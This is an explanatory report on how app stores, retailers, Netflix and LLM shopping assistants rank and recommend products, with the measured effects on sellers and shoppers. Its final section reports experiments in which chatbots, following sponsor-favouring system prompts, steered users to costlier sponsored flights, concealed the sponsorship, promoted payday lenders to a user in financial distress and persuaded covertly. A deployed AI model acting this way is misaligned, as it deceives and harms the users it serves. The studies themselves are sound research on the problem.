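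Apple's Maps app ranking first for "maps" in the App Store is weak evidence that Apple favors its own apps, since the name matches the search and many people like the app. Other results are harder to explain by the quality of the apps. In May 2018, someone who searched for "podcast" might have had to scroll past as many as 14 Apple apps, including Compass and Find My Friends, before reaching another company's app. Spotify was the top result for "music" until Apple Music joined the store in June 2016. By the end of 2018, the top eight results were all Apple apps, and Spotify was 23rd.

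Apple also held its own apps to a different standard. It told developers that ratings influenced their apps' position in search results, but many of Apple's preinstalled apps had no ratings. According to the Journal, the Podcasts app had averaged 1.7 stars out of 5 before Apple removed its reviews, and it still ranked first for "podcasts". Phillip Shoemaker, who led app review at Apple until 2016, recalled proposing that the store remove every app with fewer than two stars. He said an executive objected that this "would kill our Podcasts app". Apple said its executives did not recall the remark.

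Apple's apps did not always rank first. In a search for "spreadsheet", Google Sheets came first and Apple's Numbers eighth, and Apple's Reminders was missing from the top ten for "to do list". A rule that put every Apple app first would not produce these results.

### How a neutral rule can favour Apple

Apple denied giving its own apps any advantage. It said that its algorithm weighed 42 factors and treated all apps alike, and that the most important factor was user behaviour, such as how often people select and download an app after a search. It also said that many customers used search to find and open Apple apps already on their phones. Some results from Apple's own tests in July differed from the Journal's. Apple changed the algorithm that month, which may explain some of the differences.

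This defence describes how Apple's apps could gain an advantage without anyone intending it. Suppose 1,000 people search for "music". Of these, 400 tap Apple Music because they want to open the app that came with their phone. The other 600 want a new music app, and 250 choose Spotify while the rest choose various smaller apps. A ranker that counts every tap puts Apple Music first, by 400 to 250, but it would put Spotify first if it counted only new downloads.

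Both groups can reasonably expect a useful result. A small shortcut to the installed app, separate from the list, could help the first group while leaving the top position for apps the second group might want. Choosing a training label therefore also means choosing which users to favour, and here the choice happened to benefit the company that made it.

A second rule added the irrelevant Apple apps to the results. When searchers overwhelmingly chose one app, the software treated this as a sign that they wanted that developer's products and showed more of them. The rule could help other companies, since a search for "office" brought up several Microsoft apps. But because so many people tapped on Apple Music, it filled the results for "music" with Apple's apps. Apple's engineers told The New York Times that they had not noticed this for months.

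Apple first stopped this grouping for certain searches and then, in July 2019, for all of its own apps. Spotify complained to European regulators in March, and by April most of the Apple apps were gone from the top results for "music". On 12 July, the number of Apple apps at the top of the results fell from four to two for "TV" and from three to one for both "video" and "maps". The later fall in Amazon's brands also followed pressure from regulators. Philip Schiller, the executive in charge of Apple's store, said "This wasn't a mistake" and denied that Apple's change was a correction.

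The sudden fall is good evidence that the grouping rule, not the appeal of the individual apps, had raised many of them in the rankings. The rule does not explain Apple's first places, because the count of 735 dates from more than a month after the change. Those first places may reflect popularity, matching names, taps from people opening installed apps, or a preference that Apple has not disclosed.

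### What it cost other apps and their users

Audiobooks.com ranked first in App Store searches for "audiobooks" for nearly two years, until Apple Books replaced it in September 2018, just after Apple began marketing audiobooks directly. Audiobooks.com told the Wall Street Journal that its daily downloads fell by 25%. Apple attributed the ranking to user behaviour and said that Books had "audiobooks" among its keywords. The Next Web's *Apple denies favoring its own apps in App Store search results* (2019) cites Sensor Tower data that ranked Apple Books 223rd when Amazon's Kindle app was third.

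The marketing chief of Stitcher, a podcast app, said that most of its downloads on Google Play came from people who had searched for "podcast", whereas in Apple's store searches for the word did not register as a source of downloads. It is hard to believe that iPhone users had so little interest in finding a podcast app, though they may differ from Android users in other ways.

Developers could pay to appear above Apple's own apps in search results. Otter, a recording and transcription app, spent tens of thousands of dollars on ads for searches such as "voice memos", the name of Apple's own recorder. Its chief executive said he would rather have spent the money on AI experts to improve the app. Apple can thus profit from ranking its own app highly both when people use the app and when rivals buy ads to appear above it.

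None of this measures the loss to users. Truth on the Market's *Does Apple's Discrimination Against Rival Apps in the App Store Harm Consumers* (2019) argues that favouring Apple's apps may hurt competitors without hurting consumers or competition. The experiment with Amazon's brands gives this argument some support, since its model estimated that moving those brands down would slightly reduce consumer surplus. But that result may not apply to the App Store. Amazon shoppers see many products at once, and an Amazon battery is a real option for someone who needs batteries. Someone searching for a new podcast app learns little from seeing the Apple one already on their phone, and nothing from seeing Apple's Compass app.

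### Britain's commitments on fair ranking

On 22 October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" for their mobile platforms. The status lasts five years and allows the CMA to impose binding rules on how the companies treat other businesses. For app ranking, the CMA instead accepted voluntary commitments, which took effect on 1 April 2026.

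In *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), Apple promises a search process that does not favour its own apps or unfairly disadvantage others, and it explicitly includes the training of the algorithm. People who judge the relevance of results must work independently of the teams that make Apple's apps, and several must judge each sample query. This independence matters more now that Apple trains a language model on human judgements and uses it to produce millions of further labels, because any bias among the judges could spread to those labels.

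Apple must also announce major changes to its ranking about a week in advance and provide a way to complain. Every six months, it sends the CMA a confidential report on what the algorithm is trained to achieve and which data it uses. The CMA can also demand a demonstration of the algorithm if it needs one. The public gets less detail, because a full list of signals and weights could help dishonest developers manipulate the results.

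A rule against favouring Apple's apps does not settle how a ranker should treat taps from people who only want to open those apps. Apple has promised to prioritise user engagement as well as relevance and quality, and these taps are a measure of engagement. The regulator would have to decide whether counting these taps fairly reflects what users want or gives Apple's apps an advantage for being preinstalled.

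Some developers asked Apple and Google to promise not to favour apps that earn them higher fees. Apple takes 30% of most digital sales, so it earns $3 from a $10 purchase in another company's app and nothing from a free app without purchases or ads. Apple's reply covered only its own apps. Google added that it would not favour an app "solely" because the app was likely to bring it more revenue. A formula that multiplies the probability of an install by some power of revenue would be consistent with that wording, because revenue would never be the sole reason for an app's position. Amazon used similar wording when it said it never based a decision about search on profitability alone. The CMA considers Apple's and Google's wider promises of fair and objective ranking relevant here, and those promises may rule out such a formula.

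The ranking commitments cover unpaid search results, and Apple's commitments do not limit the number of ads around them. Google also promised to select featured and editorial content fairly, but Apple did not, and the regulator treated the matter as outside the scope of this work.

Most of the 53 responses to the CMA's consultation opposed relying on commitments and wanted binding rules. The Coalition for App Fairness, which campaigns for app developers, told Computer Weekly that the measures largely wrote down what the companies said they already did. The companies and the CMA partly agree with this. Google's *An update on the CMA's assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's existing practices as fair, objective and transparent. The CMA said it wanted to codify some existing safeguards and go further in some areas.

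The consumer group Which? was concerned that the CMA had delayed action on a separate matter, the restrictions that stop apps from sending customers elsewhere to pay. The regulator did impose binding rules on fair ranking for Google's web search in June 2026 (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*).

The CMA acknowledges that it cannot directly enforce the app-store commitments. It chose them because they could start sooner and free its staff for other work. It says it will move quickly to binding rules if the commitments fail. Apple and Google had until 30 September 2026 to submit their first half-yearly reports, and the CMA promised to publish an initial assessment before the end of the year. As of 5 December, the CMA's page *Apple's mobile platform* did not list the assessment. Its newer entries concerned contactless payments and whether apps may direct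 customers to cheaper ways of paying outside the store.

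## Measured effects on sales and on shoppers

A store can easily count the purchases that follow a click on a recommendation, but some of those shoppers would have bought the same thing anyway. To count incremental sales, which would not have happened without the recommendation, researchers have to estimate what shoppers would have done on a page without recommendations.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

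Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. This person is probably shopping for winter clothes and might have searched for a hat even without the recommendation. The researchers had browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing toolbar and agreed to share their history. Between September 2013 and May 2014, about 30% of these people's visits to Amazon product pages came from recommendations.

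To estimate how many visits the recommendations had caused, Sharma and colleagues looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level. During a surge, many people visit for that one product. If interest in the products recommended beside it stays the same, extra clicks on them must come from the recommendations. But interest in those products often changes too. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, for example, viewers may have become curious about all his books. The researchers therefore kept only surges during which direct visits to the recommended products, such as visits from search, stayed fairly steady. About 90% of the 4,774 surges met this condition.

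They then made two calculations:

causal click rate = extra clicks on recommendations ÷ extra visits

causal share of clicks = causal click rate × ordinary visits ÷ ordinary clicks

Suppose a product page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations, and a surge raises these to 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommendations would have caused only 3 of the 12 clicks from the 100 ordinary visits. The other nine probably came from people who already wanted something similar. In the real data, the causal click rate was also roughly 3%, and recommendations caused about 25% of the clicks.

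If the same share held for all of Amazon's recommendations, they would have caused about 8% of product-page visits, not 30%. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar effect. A Latin American shopping site randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users, and those who saw them viewed 5% to 9% more pages.

Sharma and colleagues consider 25% an upper limit, because shoppers would search harder if the whole site had no recommendations. But their sample could have made the estimate too low. Requiring steady traffic favoured recommended products that attracted little interest, and the surges involved unusually many ebooks.

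The other three-quarters of the clicks still have some value to shoppers. A click that replaces a search saves time, which adds to consumer surplus even if the store gains no extra visit.

### Where the 35% figure comes from

People often repeat that 35% of Amazon's sales come from recommendations. The usual source is a 2013 article on retailing by the consultancy McKinsey, which gave the figure in passing and did not explain how it was calculated. The figure most likely counts purchases that followed a click on a recommendation. Similar counts at other companies had attributed 10% to 30% of site activity and revenue to recommendations. Sharma and colleagues thought these estimates were probably much too high as measures of what recommendations cause.

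Even if 35% of sales did come through recommendations, the share that would not have happened without them would be smaller. If only a quarter of those purchases depended on the recommendation, that share would be about 9% of all sales. This figure is only an illustration, because the toolbar data covered page visits and could not identify purchases.

Randomised tests of sales have produced very different results. In the studies that Jannach and Zanker review, adding a recommender often had a small direct effect on sales, such as an increase of 0.3% or 1.8%, but the reported increase in sales value in one eBay test was 500%. At an online DVD shop, recommendations based on what other customers had bought raised sales by 35% among people who bought something, while recommendations based on what others had viewed did not raise them. The effect depends heavily on the type of shop and on what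 the company compares the recommender with.

A test covering nearly a million visits to a large department store's website compared shoppers who saw recommendations with a control group who saw none. Recommendations raised sales, but by much less than earlier claims suggested, according to the University of Florida (2018), where one of the researchers worked.

### Better matches at Wayfair

Three field experiments looked beyond sales to what shoppers gain.

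Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, tested the item-to-item recommendations that Amazon made famous. Shoppers who saw the recommendations found cheaper products that suited them better, and they used the recommendations instead of the site's other search tools.

The other two experiments took place at Wayfair, an American online retailer of furniture and home goods. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) compared the personalised rankings the company introduced with a bestseller list that was the same for everyone. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. The researchers then built a model of how people search and used it to work out what the ranking favoured and how much shoppers gained.

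They found that Wayfair's ranking gave some weight to profit, yet raised consumer surplus substantially compared with the bestseller list. A ranking can therefore favour the store and leave shoppers better off than a cruder ranking would, though it might still be worse for them than a personalised ranking that gives no weight to profit. Uğurel and Yabe also point out that some shoppers benefited much more than others.

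*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a longer test that followed 9 million Wayfair customers from January 2020 to December 2021. One randomly chosen group saw personalised rankings and the other saw bestsellers. Customers in the personalised group were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy from the same product category again. If customers returned 10 in 100 purchases under the bestseller ranking, they would return about 9 in 100 under the personalised one.

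This is some of the best available evidence that personalisation helps shoppers, although disappointed buyers may keep a heavy item to avoid sending it back. Korganbekova reports in slides on the same experiment that purchases rose by 1.4%, the average price paid by 0.5%, Wayfair's revenue by 2% and its profit by 1.3%. Profit rose by less than revenue, so Wayfair did not gain mainly by steering people to high-margin goods.

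Korganbekova and Zuber also studied the effect of giving the store less information about its customers. Apple's Safari browser may clear a person's browsing history with a site after seven days of inactivity. The researchers retrained Wayfair's model on histories cut to seven days and simulated how people would respond to its rankings. Consumer welfare fell by 19%, and price-sensitive shoppers were harmed most. Wayfair's immediate profit changed relatively little, partly because the ranking shifted towards large sellers, whose products are cheaper to ship. The welfare estimate does not account for privacy, which some shoppers may prefer to better recommendations.

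### Alibaba without personal data

An experiment with 555,800 Alibaba customers seems to show a far larger effect (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, 2023). For about half of them, Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose recommendations. Purchases fell by 81%, and mainstream products and larger sellers got more exposure, according to a summary in Harvard Business Review (2024).

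The 81% drop probably refers to purchases made through the homepage recommendations, not to everything people bought from Alibaba. The researchers changed only those recommendations, according to CKGSB, the lead researcher's business school. Customers could still use the search box. If 100 people usually bought something through the recommendations and 19 did so during the test, the other 81 may have bought nothing, or they may have searched for the item or come back the next day.

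The experiment lasted only seven hours, according to Korganbekova and Zuber. It showed that personal data made the homepage much better at selling, but it was too short to show what customers would do once they got used to a page that didn't use their data. At Wayfair, personalisation raised purchases by only 1.4%, measured over a much longer period.

### What Netflix's recommendations add

Netflix differs from an ordinary store because subscribers pay a fixed fee rather than paying for each film, but its researchers have published unusually detailed estimates of what a recommender contributes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from recommendations. Like Amazon's 35%, this figure measures where people clicked, not what they would have watched without the recommendations.

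Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of 2 million American subscribers among about 7,000 titles. They measured engagement by whether a person watched anything on a given day, and estimated how it would change if Netflix replaced its recommender:

| Replacement | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
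| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

So even a page of random suggestions would keep most of the engagement, although people could still search or continue a series they had started. To check the model, the researchers ran an experiment that showed some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what viewers did.

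Zielnicki and colleagues also found that people to whom Netflix recommended a title were much more likely to watch it than average users who did not get the recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix had picked people who were likely to watch the title anyway. About 7% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, which was to triple the chance of watching. The remaining 42% arose because recommendations had a larger effect on the people Netflix picked than on others.

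If an average user has a 0.1% chance of watching a certain film without a recommendation, these shares imply that the people Netflix picks have about a 1.6% chance without one and a 3.0% chance with one. So about half of their viewing of the film would have happened anyway. The effect on total viewing is even smaller, because someone who misses one film often watches another.

Aridor and colleagues measured the effect of two months of ordinary engineering work on Netflix's recommender. From February to April 2025, in an experiment with more than 8.5 million people, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on an old version while another received every improvement as it came out. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%.

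People in the improved group finished or watched a substantial part of 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but the share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the recommender persuaded people to try additional titles they liked a little less than their usual choices. A subscriber may benefit from this if the alternative is watching nothing, or may lose time better spent sleeping. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about user welfare because they cannot determine from their model why recommendations change what people watch.

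### When sellers raise their prices

Personalised rankings can affect the prices sellers set, a problem Netflix does not have. They show each product mainly to people who like it, and those people may be willing to pay more. In a 2025 conference presentation, Kaye, an economist at MIT, estimated that personalising hotel rankings raises consumer surplus by the equivalent of 2.3% of booking revenue, or $4.60 on a $200 booking, if hotels keep their prices the same, but lowers overall welfare once hotels adjust their prices to the new ranking.

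*Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar conclusion about sellers that let software set their prices. When each shopper sees their own best matches first, a price cut does less to move a product up the page, so sellers have less reason to make one. Shoppers may end up worse off even though each seller charges everyone the same price.

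An ordinary A/B test would miss price increases that sellers make in response to a new ranking. Suppose the ranking helps shoppers find kettles that are worth $3 more to them. In a test on 1% of visitors, sellers barely notice and keep their prices the same, so the test shows a gain of $3. After the store introduces the ranking for everyone, sellers raise their prices by $4, and each buyer is $1 worse off than before. Even a test on half the visitors would miss much of the harm, because both groups would pay the higher price.

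### The effect of position

Items that people already like usually get good positions, so a product at the top of a page may sell well because of its position, its quality or both. Researchers can separate the two effects by ranking products at random.

In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2018) studied searches on the travel site Expedia that listed hotels in random order. People were more likely to click on a hotel if it was higher on the page, but among those who clicked, its position made no difference to whether they booked. Suppose 10% of visitors click on a hotel at the top of the page, 4% click on it near the bottom, and a fifth of those who click then book. Moving the hotel down cuts its bookings from 20 to 8 per 1,000 visitors, although it is just as attractive to anyone who looks at it.

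This suggests that position matters mainly because it determines what people consider. A high position did not seem to make people book a hotel they had examined and would otherwise have rejected, which is reassuring in one respect. But it also means that a store can take sales away from a good product just by moving it down, and shoppers won't know what they missed. Kaye finds that people look at the top results both to save effort and because they expect better items there. If so, a store that sells its top positions benefits from the trust shoppers have developed in its unpaid ranking.

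Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, studied how much a hotel site's choice of ranking objective matters. Cheaper and more appealing hotels gained the most bookings from a higher position. Greminger then used a model of how people search to compare rankings designed for different goals with a random ranking. The ranking designed for consumer welfare also raised the site's revenue, because the increase in bookings outweighed the lower average price. The ranking designed for revenue achieved more than 70% of the welfare ranking's gain in consumer welfare.

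At least for hotels, ranking for revenue therefore still seems to give shoppers most of the benefit of a good ranking. They miss up to 30% of the gain they would get if the site ranked for their benefit instead. Average gains were small in every case, since most visitors never book a hotel, whatever the order of the list.

### Ratings that change what people will pay

Recommenders sometimes also show a predicted rating, such as "4.5 stars for you". In the experiments mentioned earlier, from *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius and colleagues showed people such ratings for individual songs and asked how much they would pay for each song. In one experiment the ratings were random, and in another the researchers raised or lowered a working recommender's predictions. People offered more for songs with higher ratings in both experiments.

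Psychologists call this anchoring. A number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose a song costs 99 cents and would be worth 80 cents to a listener who had seen no rating. After seeing a random five-star rating, the same listener is willing to pay $1.10, so they buy the song. An economist who works from the purchase would record a consumer surplus of 11 cents, but the buyer has lost 19 cents.

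The effect may be smaller in a real store. People find it hard to say what a song is worth, and a few cents hardly matter to them, whereas a shopper can compare the price of a kettle with the prices of a dozen others. Real predicted ratings also contain useful information, so paying some attention to them is reasonable. But the experiments show that people will follow a rating even when it is meaningless, so they could not easily protect themselves against a store that inflated its predictions.

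### Bestsellers and obscure products

Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) used a mathematical model and simulations to challenge the expectation, common in the early 2000s, that online recommendations would help obscure products find buyers. Recommenders that learn from sales tend to recommend popular products because they have little information about products that few people have bought. Search Engine Watch's *Search Beats Recommendations, By The Long Tail* (2007) reported the conclusion of an early version of the work, that recommendations made purchases less diverse overall.

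Individual shoppers can still discover more products. Suppose three customers have each bought a different book, and all three then buy the same bestseller because the store recommends it. Each customer has now bought two different books instead of one, but the bestseller makes up half of the six sales, whereas each book made up a third before.

Lee and Hosanagar (2019) later found this pattern in a randomised experiment with more than a million users on the website of a large North American retailer. "Customers who bought this" recommendations made total sales less diverse than they were without recommendations, even though individual customers' purchases did not always become less varied. Recommendations based on purchases had a stronger effect than those based on views.

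Newer experiments point the other way. At Wayfair, products from small and niche sellers were 15% more likely to appear near the top of a personalised ranking than of a bestseller ranking. At Netflix, improvements to the recommender reduced concentration, which Aridor and colleagues measured with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index:

HHI = sum of each title's share of viewing, squared

If one title accounts for half of all viewing and five others for 10% each, the index is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01, or 0.30. If the leading title falls to 40% and a sixth small title gains the other 10%, the index falls to 0.22. In the Netflix experiment, the index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

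The gains went to moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues divided the catalogue into the top 5% of titles by number of plays, the bottom 50% and those in between. Viewing shifted from the top group to the middle and hardly changed for the bottom half. Their explanation is that a recommender falls back on popular titles when it has too little evidence about the others. A better recommender needs less evidence, so it can recommend titles with a fair number of viewers, but the most obscure titles still have too few.

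Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, Wayfair's experiment compared them with a bestseller list, and Netflix's compared them with a slightly older recommender. A "customers who bought this" list can concentrate sales more than an ordinary shop page, while a personalised ranking spreads sales more widely than a bestseller list.

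### Learning from its own suggestions

Position and popularity can reinforce each other. People buy what they see, and the recommender learns from what they buy and shows them more products like it. Suppose two sleeping mats are equally good, but by chance one has sold 11 and the other 10. The store puts the mat with more total sales first. Each week 1,000 people visit, and 10% buy the first mat on the page while 5% buy the second.

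| | Total sales of mat A | Total sales of mat B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 |
| After 1 week | 111 | 60 |
| After 2 weeks | 211 | 110 |
| After 10 weeks | 1,011 | 510 |

After ten weeks, the store has sold almost twice as many of mat A as of mat B. A model trained on these records would score mat A as the one shoppers prefer, and would correctly predict that it will sell better next week. Offline tests would confirm the prediction, because the test data come from the same page. Uğurel and Yabe cite research showing that when predictions change the behaviour they describe, repeated retraining may never reach the result that is best for users.

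They also cite a simulation of software that recommends places to visit. In the simulation, individuals went to a greater variety of places, but visits overall became more concentrated on the most popular ones, as in the example of the three book buyers.

A store can break the loop by sometimes changing the order at random. If it showed mat B first to half its visitors, the two mats would sell equally well and the model would rate them equally. Netflix's recommender includes some random variation for this purpose, which also allowed Zielnicki and colleagues to separate the effect of a recommendation from people's own tastes. However, random variation gives some users less promising suggestions. It also takes longest to help products that few people want, because the store must show each one many times to find out whether it suits anyone.

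### Missing evidence about welfare

Most of these experiments measure sales better than they measure whether buyers were happy with their purchases. Wayfair's lasted long enough to record returns and later purchases, but few others did. A sofa can seem fine for a month and sag after a year, and someone who overspends through dozens of small purchases may not notice until the credit-card bill arrives.

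Estimates of consumer surplus have the weakness described earlier: they treat people's choices as evidence of what a product is worth to them. Shoppers who buy more because a ranking suits them can look identical in the data to those who buy more because it tempts them.

Uğurel and Yabe add that nobody can observe what a particular person would have experienced without a recommendation. A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect, but that average can be positive even when some people lose. If 90 shoppers each gain $2 and 10 compulsive shoppers each lose $15, the average gain is 30 cents.

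Companies also control most of the data. All six researchers on the 2026 Netflix experiment worked for Netflix at the time, and Zuber worked for Wayfair. The retailer in the study by Donnelly and colleagues could review the manuscript before its release and ask them to remove trade secrets. These ties do not make the results wrong, and outsiders could not have run experiments of this size. But a company has little reason to publish a test in which better sales came with more returns, so the published studies may be more favourable than the full set of tests companies have run. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by using browser records instead of Amazon's own, but those records did not show what anyone bought.

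## Shopping assistants built on language models

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. A shopper who searches a store for a sleeping mat sees dozens and can scroll past the first few. One who asks a chatbot may see three, or only one, with a paragraph about why it is suitable. Asking a chatbot saves effort and lets people describe needs that are hard to put into keywords. But shoppers see fewer alternatives, and if money influenced the choice, there may be no separate sponsored result for them to skip.

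### How an assistant arrives at a suggestion

A shopping assistant can draw its candidate products from a store's catalogue, a web search or what the model learned in training. A model that relies on training alone may suggest products that have changed or never existed.

A shopping assistant built on a language model can recommend products without a ranking formula. The model writes its answer word by word, based on its training, the conversation and the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that users normally don't see. A store that wants to favour profitable products can add a sentence to the system prompt instead of setting a weight for profit margin, though it can't know in advance how much that sentence will affect the recommendations.

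The reasons an assistant gives for its recommendations are a poor guide to how the model chose them. In *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs*, Motger, Franch and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to recommend apps and explain their rankings. The models gave 16 kinds of reason, which only partly matched the signals that app stores use, such as downloads and ratings. The researchers warn that a model may produce such reasons after the fact. When the researchers told the models which criteria to use, the models' lists agreed with one another less.

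### Three ways for money to enter

A company that runs a shopping assistant can show ads beside an answer without changing it. It can also take a commission on sales, which gives it a reason to prefer some answers, or have the model work sponsored products into the answer. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that working ads into answers lowered models' scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks, so an ordinary test of answer quality could easily miss the practice.

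Amazon has had a shopping assistant, Rufus, since 2024. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google extended ads to its AI Overviews, the written summaries above search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, showing them to adults on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that each ad is labelled and separate from the answer. The company matches ads to the user's current conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads. It keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, and people on the free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day.

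ChatGPT also shows products when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says these results "are not ads".

OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. By 31 August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and ads in 89 countries. But Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's goal was $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. Even if ads had earned at the August rate since their launch, they would have brought in only about $0.55 billion by 31 August, leaving nearly $2 billion to earn in the last four months of the year. OpenAI therefore has a strong incentive to make its ads more effective.

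In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, though these measures miss any influence that people don't notice. OpenAI's promise about answers would be stronger if it also covered the tests used to choose between versions of ChatGPT. A version that encourages longer conversations about products creates more chances to show ads, even if no ad affects any particular answer. Amazon's staff described a similarly indirect way for profit to affect its search ranking.

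OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a newer ad format, "Sponsored Agents", in September. Someone who clicks on an ad can start talking to an agent that the business sponsors. The user has chosen to talk to a seller, as in a shop, but the seller can now tailor its pitch to each reply.

### When the company and the shopper want different things

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when their instructions favour a sponsor. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to prioritise certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much.

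Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Their recommendations varied more consistently with how much the extra cost would matter to the user than with the size of the company's commission.

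In another test, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned a sponsored flight, and GPT-5.1 did so in over 80% of cases. When they did, models failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, so checking the facts in these answers would not have exposed the problem.

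An instruction to serve only the customer reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations in many models but raised it in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, often above 90%. A company that adds such an instruction to its system prompt therefore still has to test the result.

In the experiment, a mild hint was enough to make many assistants act against the interests of the person they were helping, without anyone retraining them. The models were arguably doing roughly what their operator had asked. The experiment doesn't show that any travel site gives such instructions, and companies have since released newer models.

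Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten models whose weights are public and on two older OpenAI models. Their first attempt put the rate of sponsored recommendations at only 4.7%, because the model judging the answers kept running out of space before giving a verdict. After they fixed this, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the two OpenAI models, the same request lowered the rate from 53% to zero.

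Asking for a table of options takes little effort, but shoppers have to think of it, and the table helps only if it includes the better option. In another test, a user in financial distress asked for help while the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which make small loans that are usually very expensive. The two OpenAI models promoted one in all 200 trials, and the other ten models did so in about 96% of theirs.

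### Whether shoppers notice

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. In the table, the detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

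| How participants saw the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

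The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote about the sponsored books, and it was similar for all five models in the experiment. Putting those books first in the chat made little difference. Ads outside the answer, which is where OpenAI promises to keep them, are therefore probably much less powerful than sponsored text within it.

The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce its influence, but the conversations were about public policy. About a fifth of the people who saw that disclosure could not correctly recall it afterwards. (The law on disclosure belongs to the next section.)

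It is less clear that the persuaded readers ended up worse off. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money, compared with about 1% in the search group.

This is roughly what one would expect if the sponsored books were as good as the others, and they should have been, because the researchers chose them at random. Participants also paid nothing for their books. A store may promote the expensive mat or the thin one. The same persuasion could then cost buyers a lot, and the experiment gives little reason to think they would notice.

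### Agents that buy

An assistant can also complete the purchase. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store to find out how such agents choose. It showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, changed prices and ratings, and gave products labels, all at random. They summarised the results with a score for each product:

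chance of buying a product = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all eight products

The table shows what would happen to a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

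All three agents were less likely to buy a product labelled as an ad, which should please shoppers. But they relied heavily on "Overall Pick", a label that the store itself awards. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label added 1.897 to a product's score, and each unit of the logarithm of price subtracted 2.190. The price increase that exactly cancels the label is therefore:

e^(1.897 ÷ 2.190) = 2.38

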